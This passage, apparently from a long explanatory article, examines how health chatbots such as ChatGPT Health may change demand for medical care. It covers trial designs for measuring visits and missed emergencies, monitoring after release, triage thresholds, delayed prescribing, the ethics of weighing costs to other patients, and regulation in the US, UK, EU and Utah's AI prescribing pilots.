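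Missed emergencies are even harder to study. If 1% of participants had an emergency, a trial with 25,600 people per arm would include about 256 emergencies in each arm. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of emergencies that received care would require about 350 per arm. A trial large enough to show that a chatbot reduced visits could still be too small to show that the reduction was safe.

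Ideally, researchers would count actual visits, because many people don't do what they say they will. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study of both patients' intentions and the care they got, which concluded that an AI symptom checker promoted more appropriate use of care. To credit the tool for such a change, researchers would need to compare its users with a similar group that didn't use it, since people also change their plans when a symptom fades.

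### Harm that individual trials miss

A trial that randomizes individuals can miss harm to other people, however large it is. Suppose a clinic fills all 200 of its weekly appointments, and half of its patients get a chatbot. Each half used to take 100 appointments, but the chatbot users now book sooner and take 110, leaving 90 for everyone else. The trial would show 22% more visits in the chatbot group, although the clinic saw as many patients as before. The harm to people who couldn't get an appointment would look like evidence that people without a chatbot go to the doctor less.

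If the clinic instead took everyone and the queue got longer, both groups would wait longer and the trial would find no difference between them. Antibiotic resistance has the same problem, because resistant bacteria can spread to people in either group.

The usual solution is to randomize whole towns, in what researchers call a cluster trial. People in the same town share doctors, opening hours and outbreaks, so each additional person provides less new information. The required number of people grows by a factor of

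1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the number of people per town and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between towns. With an ICC of 0.01, visit rates of 20% on average would typically vary by about 4 points from town to town. With 1,000 people per town, the factor is 11, and the trial needs about 281,000 people per arm, in 281 towns.

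Adding people in each town barely reduces the number of towns the trial needs. With 10,000 people per town, it would still need 259 towns per arm. Comparing each town with its own earlier visit rate reduces that number much more, because most differences between towns persist from year to year.

To measure spillovers directly, researchers could offer the chatbot to a random half of residents in some towns and to nobody in others. If people without the chatbot wait longer for care in the towns where it was offered, the likely cause is their neighbors' use of it. Antibiotic resistance spreads too slowly and too far for even this design to measure, so a trial would have to count antibiotic courses and estimate the resistance they cause.

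### Releasing a chatbot in stages

A company could get similar evidence by releasing a new version in some regions a few months before others, in random order. Researchers would then compare the change in visits in the regions with the new version to the change elsewhere. If visits rose by 6% in the first group and 4% in the second, the best estimate of the effect would be a rise of 2%.

Suppose an American company did this with 25 states in each group, and each state's visits typically fluctuated at random by about 1%. The comparison could then detect changes as small as about 0.8%. That may not be sensitive enough for a new feature. If one in ten residents used it and made 5% more visits, total visits would rise by only 0.5%.

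Releasing ChatGPT Health to American adults state by state in random order would have taken longer, but it could have provided much better evidence on demand for care than anything available now. The random order matters because companies may otherwise begin with the most eager users or the easiest markets.

Staged release gives an imperfect comparison because people travel and share advice across borders, and many already use another company's chatbot. It also measures only the effect of the new version or feature, not of chatbots in general.

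### What to monitor after release

Once everyone has access, there is no comparison group, but health records can still provide warnings of harm. A rise in total visits or tests isn't enough to show harm, because some of the extra ones may be useful.

| Record | Possible sign of unneeded care | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | More visits, a smaller share of which need treatment | News coverage, a mild outbreak |
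| Antibiotic dispensing | More courses after visits for colds | Doctors recording illnesses differently |
| Tests and scans | More tests, a smaller share of which find serious disease | New guidelines, cheaper scans |
| Diagnoses | More early disease, with no change in late disease or deaths | Better scanners, new screening programs |

Suppose 1,000 scans a month used to reveal 50 serious problems, and after an update 1,200 scans a month reveal 52. The share of scans with a serious finding falls only from 5% to 4.3%, but the extra 200 scans revealed two more problems, a rate of 1%.

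The same records can reveal the opposite harm. If chatbots were keeping people away from care they needed, hospitals might see more burst appendixes and doctors might diagnose more cancers at a late stage.

Visits could change within days of an update, while overdiagnosis might take years to recognize, as it did with thyroid cancer in South Korea. A jump in visits would be stronger evidence against an update if it began the same week and ended when the company reversed the update.

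Clinics could ask patients at check-in whether they had consulted a chatbot and what it had recommended. After the visit, a doctor could record whether the patient had needed to come. This would give a rough positive predictive value for chatbots' advice to seek care among the people who followed it, but it would leave out everyone who stayed home.

### A minimum report

No single study can cover all of this, but a company that offers health advice could publish five figures for each major version. The table lists them along with the public evidence on ChatGPT Health.

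| Figure | What to report | Evidence on ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | A separate rate for each level of urgency | 65% for home care, from four scenarios |
| Under-triage | A separate rate for each level of urgency | 52% for emergencies, from two scenarios |
| Share of advice followed | Separate rates for advice to seek care and advice to stay home | None found |
| Net change in visits | The difference from similar people without the chatbot | None found |
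| Sensitivity to wording and format | Results for the same cases in several wordings, with free and multiple-choice answers | Some on wording; format tested only in other models |

Each figure needs a margin of error and a description of the cases or people behind it. Rajkomar and colleagues propose that every health benchmark come with a standard profile of its questions, just as clinical trial reports describe their participants. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also want evaluations to report how often the human judges disagreed, and to consider patients with test results separately from those who can only describe symptoms.

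The two figures on what people do matter most for demand and are the hardest to get. A company could estimate the other three in a few weeks with written cases, so it has little excuse for not publishing them.

### Who holds the data

AI companies have the conversations, while hospitals, insurers and pharmacies have records of what happened next. Outside researchers rarely have either, and matching the two would require users' consent and careful privacy protection. To estimate how often people follow the advice, researchers would need only the date, model version and recommended level of care for each conversation from the AI companies, not the text.

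A few organizations already have both kinds of data. A health system with its own chatbot can compare the advice with later visits. The hospital in Sichuan could measure spending because it knew which patients had received the link. OpenAI may be able to do something similar for ChatGPT Health users who connect their medical records and agree to the research, but those users aren't typical, and OpenAI would have to create a comparison group.

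The companies also design many of the tests. OpenAI wrote HealthBench and HealthBench Professional and uses them to grade its own models, and Google's parent company paid for the Boston study. Companies therefore largely decide what to count, though that doesn't make the results wrong. Nobody else can repeat the study exactly, because Google hasn't released AMIE's code or prompts, partly because it worries about unsupervised medical use.

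Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer at Mount Sinai Health, believes third parties should test medical chatbots, through either a regulator or a trade group that awards a seal of approval, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. To do this well, they would need access to the product people use, with its hidden instructions, because the underlying model may behave differently. They would also need cases that no model has seen in training. The 45 vignettes from the 2015 audit of symptom checkers, which *AcuityBench* reuses, have been public for more than a decade.

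Outsiders also need to know what users ask and when the model changes. The analysis of 500,000 Copilot conversations shows that a company can learn the mix of questions from its logs, and a breakdown by urgency would let researchers weight their vignettes to match actual use. It would take almost no effort for a company to publish the dates on which it changed its model or instructions, and any hospital could then check whether its visits jumped in the same week as a change.

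## Ways to reduce unneeded care without missing emergencies

If hospital records showed that a chatbot update had sent too many people to the doctor, the quickest way to reduce false alarms would be to make the chatbot recommend care less readily. It would then miss more emergencies, unless it also got better at telling who is sick. The table shows this tradeoff for the earlier example of a million conversations, 10,000 of which describe emergencies.

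| System | Emergencies caught | False-alarm rate | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 95% | 10% | 500 | 99,000 |
| Higher threshold | 90% | 5% | 1,000 | 49,500 |
| Better information | 95% | 5% | 500 | 49,500 |

The first two rows describe the same system with different cutoffs. The system gives each case an urgency score. Scores for emergencies and for other cases form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. In the third row, better information moves the curves about 12% further apart. With a slightly lower cutoff, the better-informed system could outperform the original on both measures, catching 97% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of 8%.

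Raising the original system's threshold avoids 99 false alarms for each additional missed emergency. This reduces total harm only if a missed emergency is less than 99 times as bad as an unneeded visit. In the invented numbers used earlier, it is 20 times as bad. Giving the system better information doesn't require first agreeing on how much worse a missed emergency is.

### Asking before advising

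The easiest way for a chatbot to get better information is to ask the user. Suppose 10,000 people tell a chatbot only that they have a bad headache, and ten of them have a bleed around the brain. The chatbot can't tell them apart, so it must either send all 10,000 to emergency care or miss all ten bleeds. Suppose it then asks whether the pain reached its worst within a minute, and 90% of the people with a bleed and 5% of the others say yes. Sending only those who say yes causes about 500 false alarms and misses one bleed.

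The question helps because a "no" counts too, unlike in the rule-based symptom checkers described earlier.

Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that chatbots need to get much better at asking for details that patients may not know are relevant. The way users ask questions makes this harder. In *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice*, Spivey describes a Duke University team that collected 11,000 real health conversations. Patients often ask what to do about a diagnosis they have made themselves, or what dose to take of a drug they have already chosen. Someone who asks how much amoxicillin to take for sinusitis may first need to hear that the cause is probably a virus.

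Ayman Ali, a surgical resident who works with the team, says that doctors look for the concern behind a patient's question, and that language models don't redirect people in the same way. The team is now studying how often clinicians on a Reddit forum answer a slightly different question from the one the patient asked, which could give developers a baseline for chatbots.

No trial seems to have tested whether asking users more questions reduces unneeded visits. Extra questions could also backfire, because people use chatbots for health mainly for speed, and some would leave before getting an answer.

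Developers can also add fixed rules for the most dangerous situations, which in principle lets them recommend care less readily in others. But a rule that responds to the wrong details is dangerous. In the ChatGPT Health study, as Lin recounts, people with suicidal thoughts were less likely to get crisis help if they had already identified a method than if they hadn't, even though having a method in mind generally means the danger is greater.

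### Waiting with a plan

Delayed prescribing is a well-tested way for doctors to treat fewer people without leaving those who get worse untreated. The patient gets an antibiotic prescription but agrees to use it only if the illness gets worse or fails to improve. The usual delay is two or three days, or up to a week for chest infections, according to *Guidance on C-reactive protein point-of-care testing*.

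In randomized trials, about 30% of people given a delayed prescription for antibiotics took them, compared with 93% of those given one to start immediately.

Stuart, Hounkpatin and colleagues (2021), in *Delayed antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infections*, combined the records of 55,682 patients from nine trials and four observational studies. Two to four days after the appointment, symptoms were no worse overall with a delayed prescription than with immediate antibiotics, though they were slightly worse in children under five, by 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. The illness lasted 11.4 days with the delay, compared with 10.9 without it. Hospital admissions and deaths were somewhat less common with the delay, but the difference could be due to chance.

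Prescribing nothing and telling patients when to come back reduces antibiotic use even further, to 13% of patients compared with 27% after a delayed prescription. But Stuart and colleagues found that patients with a delayed prescription had 28% lower odds of returning to the doctor and were slightly more satisfied. A clinic short of appointments might therefore prefer delayed prescriptions, while one worried mainly about antibiotic resistance might prefer to prescribe nothing.

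Waiting may also change what patients expect next time. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* lists three trials that compared delayed with immediate prescriptions. In two of them, fewer patients in the delayed group believed antibiotics were effective afterwards (60% versus 87%, and 46% versus 76%). The third found no difference.

A chatbot can give similar advice without a prescription. It might tell someone with a cough to wait until Sunday, see a doctor if it hasn't improved by then, and go immediately if breathing becomes difficult. Models already give conditional advice fairly often, but "see a doctor if it gets worse" is much less useful without a date and a list of the symptoms that count as worse.

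The trials don't show that this would be safe from a chatbot, because their patients had already seen a clinician, who could listen to their lungs and exclude those who looked seriously ill. Sometimes a clinician can also use a quick blood test for C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation. The guidance suggests considering a delayed prescription for patients with a chest infection whose level is intermediate. An extra test can prevent an unneeded treatment if someone has decided in advance what each result will mean.

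### Checking again the next day

A chatbot that followed up with users could use a higher threshold, because it would have a second chance to catch emergencies it had missed. In the second row of the table, the chatbot tells 1,000 people with emergencies and 940,500 others that they can stay home. Suppose they all answer a message the next morning, and the chatbot then recognizes half of the missed emergencies and wrongly sends in 2% of the others. It would miss 500 emergencies and cause about 68,300 false alarms. With the original threshold and no follow-up, it also missed 500 emergencies but caused 99,000 false alarms.

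That calculation leaves out the effect of the overnight delay, which matters little for a slowly worsening infection but a lot for a heart attack. It also assumes that everyone replies. Only 31% of Symptomate's chatbot users answered its survey, and at that response rate the follow-up would find 155 of the 1,000 missed emergencies. Follow-up therefore makes most sense for complaints that rarely become dangerous overnight.

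### Explaining tests and using local information

People can't weigh a test's harms if they have never heard of them. A chatbot asked about PSA screening could mention that the European trial found about 12 extra diagnoses for each prostate cancer death prevented. Some men would still reasonably want the test. It's unclear how many would change their minds, because nobody seems to have compared such explanations from a chatbot with the usual advice to "ask your doctor".

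Local guidelines have better evidence behind them, at least for antibiotics, from the Oxford chatbot study described earlier. But that study measured the quality of answers, not whether patients got fewer unneeded drugs.

Information about local capacity is harder to use well. A chatbot with live waiting times could send a person with a sprained ankle to a quiet clinic instead of a full emergency department, which would reduce the harm to other patients without denying anyone care. But if it tells 500 people on the same evening that one clinic is quiet, that clinic will get crowded. The chatbot would have to spread its recommendations across clinics and keep updating them, as navigation apps do with traffic.

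### Whether a chatbot should weigh costs to other people

Most of these remedies pose no ethical dilemma, because even a chatbot designed to serve only its user should advise against overuse. The hard cases are people between the earlier model's two thresholds, 4.8% and 9.5%, who would benefit from care but whose care would harm others more than it helps them.

One view is that a chatbot should consider only the interests of the person asking and ignore the effects on others. People describe embarrassing symptoms honestly because they expect help. If they suspected the chatbot of rationing care, some would exaggerate to get the answer they wanted, and the chatbot would become worse at identifying who is sick. Companies are also poorly suited to rationing care. Nobody elected them, users have no way to appeal, and a chatbot paid for by an insurer could present saving the insurer money as concern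 for other patients.

Supporters of the opposite view point out that doctors sometimes withhold an antibiotic that has a small chance of helping, to slow resistance, and that emergency staff make people with sprained ankles wait while they treat someone with a stroke. This practice, called stewardship, is an accepted part of medicine. But a chatbot usually can't examine the patient, as a doctor can, or see who else is waiting, as emergency staff can.

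Scale is a better argument for stewardship by chatbots, because many users of a popular chatbot wait behind one another for care. Suppose that a third of the people harmed by each extra visit use the same chatbot. If the chatbot served its users as a group, it would count a third of the harm to others, and its threshold would be 6.3%. So even a chatbot that is completely loyal to its users can be justified in using a higher threshold than the one that is best for a single user.

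A chatbot could tell users about the strain on health services without withholding advice. For instance, it could tell someone with a mild rash that the emergency department is very busy tonight and that a pharmacist could probably help tomorrow. Alternatively, it could consider other people only when two options are about equally good for the user. Or a public body could openly set the threshold for recommending emergency care, as expert panels do for screening, so that companies don't have to decide how many missed emergencies to accept in exchange for shorter queues.

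Telling users that their visit may lengthen the wait for others can also do harm. Conscientious people are the most likely to stay home to spare others, and some of them are elderly patients who already hate to bother a doctor about chest pain. A chatbot shouldn't mention the queue to anyone who might have an emergency. For everyone else, disclosing the effect on other patients and using it only to decide close calls seems better than either extreme, because users can still trust the advice and other patients still benefit.

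### When the alternative is no care

Many people who ask a chatbot about their health would otherwise search the web rather than see a doctor. Swenson and Sanders (2026), in *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, report that about 4 in 10 recent users in the West Health–Gallup poll wanted help outside normal business hours, about 3 in 10 did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and roughly 2 in 10 had no time to make an appointment. Karandeep Singh, a health AI official at the University of California San Diego, compares chatbots to a better entry point for web search.

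A strong reason not to ban chatbots from discussing symptoms is that even a mediocre adviser can help someone who would otherwise have none, and a ban would hurt poorer users most.

Someone who can't afford an appointment needs to know whether they can safely wait, what to watch for and where to find free or low-cost care, so poor access to doctors is a weak argument for over-triage. People with the least access benefit most from better advice about when to stay home. They also benefit most from reliable recognition of emergencies, because there may be nobody else to notice a mistake.

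### What regulators cover

Under American, British and EU law, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose. So a general chatbot that answers health questions can fall outside the rules that apply to a purpose-built diagnostic program, even if far more people use it for diagnosis.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not currently oversee commercial chatbots, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

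In January 2026, the FDA moved in the other direction for some products by revising its policies on low-risk wellness products and software that helps clinicians make decisions. *Digital Health Policy*, an analysis by the law firm Foley, interprets the changes as an attempt to relax restrictions on wearables. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA, unusually, didn't ask for public comment first. Looser rules for wearables could affect overdiagnosis, since watches can monitor millions of people who feel well.

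The agency's thinking on generative AI is at an early stage. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August, isn't even draft guidance. It attracted hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that the FDA proposes to assess risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what happens if someone relies on an incorrect output. This would work well for a missed heart attack, but much of the harm at population scale comes from advice that is not incorrect. A suggestion to see a doctor about a cough would count as low-risk by both criteria, however many million people received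 it.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device's release if the device is monitored more closely afterwards. That monitoring could eventually cover effects on visits, tests and prescriptions, but Covington expects that formal policy may be months or years away. The paper also leaves open which functions count as devices.

Britain is revising its rules too. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare. The medicines regulator is also starting a new phase of AI Airlock, a program for AI medical devices, which will focus on monitoring devices already on the market. The program would presumably not cover a general chatbot with no stated medical purpose.

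The EU comes closest to covering population effects. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which it defines to include foreseeable negative effects on public health. A surge in unneeded antibiotic use could fit that definition. But the act doesn't require developers to count antibiotic courses or doctors' visits, and American and British rules don't seem to require this of general chatbots either.

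### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has allowed AI to issue some prescriptions, with oversight that loosens in stages. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state approved a system from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments, starting at $4.99 a month. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't cover severe acne.

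*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the pilot's three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the 500 patients in the second stage, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The pilot ends in October 2027.

Having physicians review an AI's first prescriptions is a sensible way to catch bad ones while few people are exposed to them, but it can't rule out rare errors. If physicians found no serious error among 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 600 in every 100,000 patients.

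Reviewing prescriptions one at a time can't show how many people would have been fine without treatment. The service costs $4.99 a month and requires no office visit, so it may attract many people with a few pimples who would never have seen a doctor. A reviewer could reasonably approve every prescription, but if the treatments include antibiotic creams, total antibiotic use could still rise.

The weekly sample also consists of prescriptions the AI has issued, so it would miss patients the system wrongly turned away. It would not show whether dermatologists gain time for patients at risk of skin cancer, as Nolla hopes, or get busier because more people start to worry about their skin.

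An older Utah pilot comes closer to measuring such effects. Its AI system, made by Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

About three months into Utah's Doctronic pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* explains that the pilot started with safety data and would later add economic and public health outcomes, including effects on different groups of patients.

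That order is understandable, but it means the population data will arrive only when physicians are checking less. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board has urged officials to suspend the pilot. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review in such programs becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

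Continuous review of every prescription would be safer for individual patients but would not reveal a rise in total treatment. To detect one, Utah could base each new stage on pharmacy records as well as physicians' reviews. For example, before the acne system moved to weekly samples, the state could check how many of the system's patients had never had a prescription for acne before and whether dermatologists were prescribing less.
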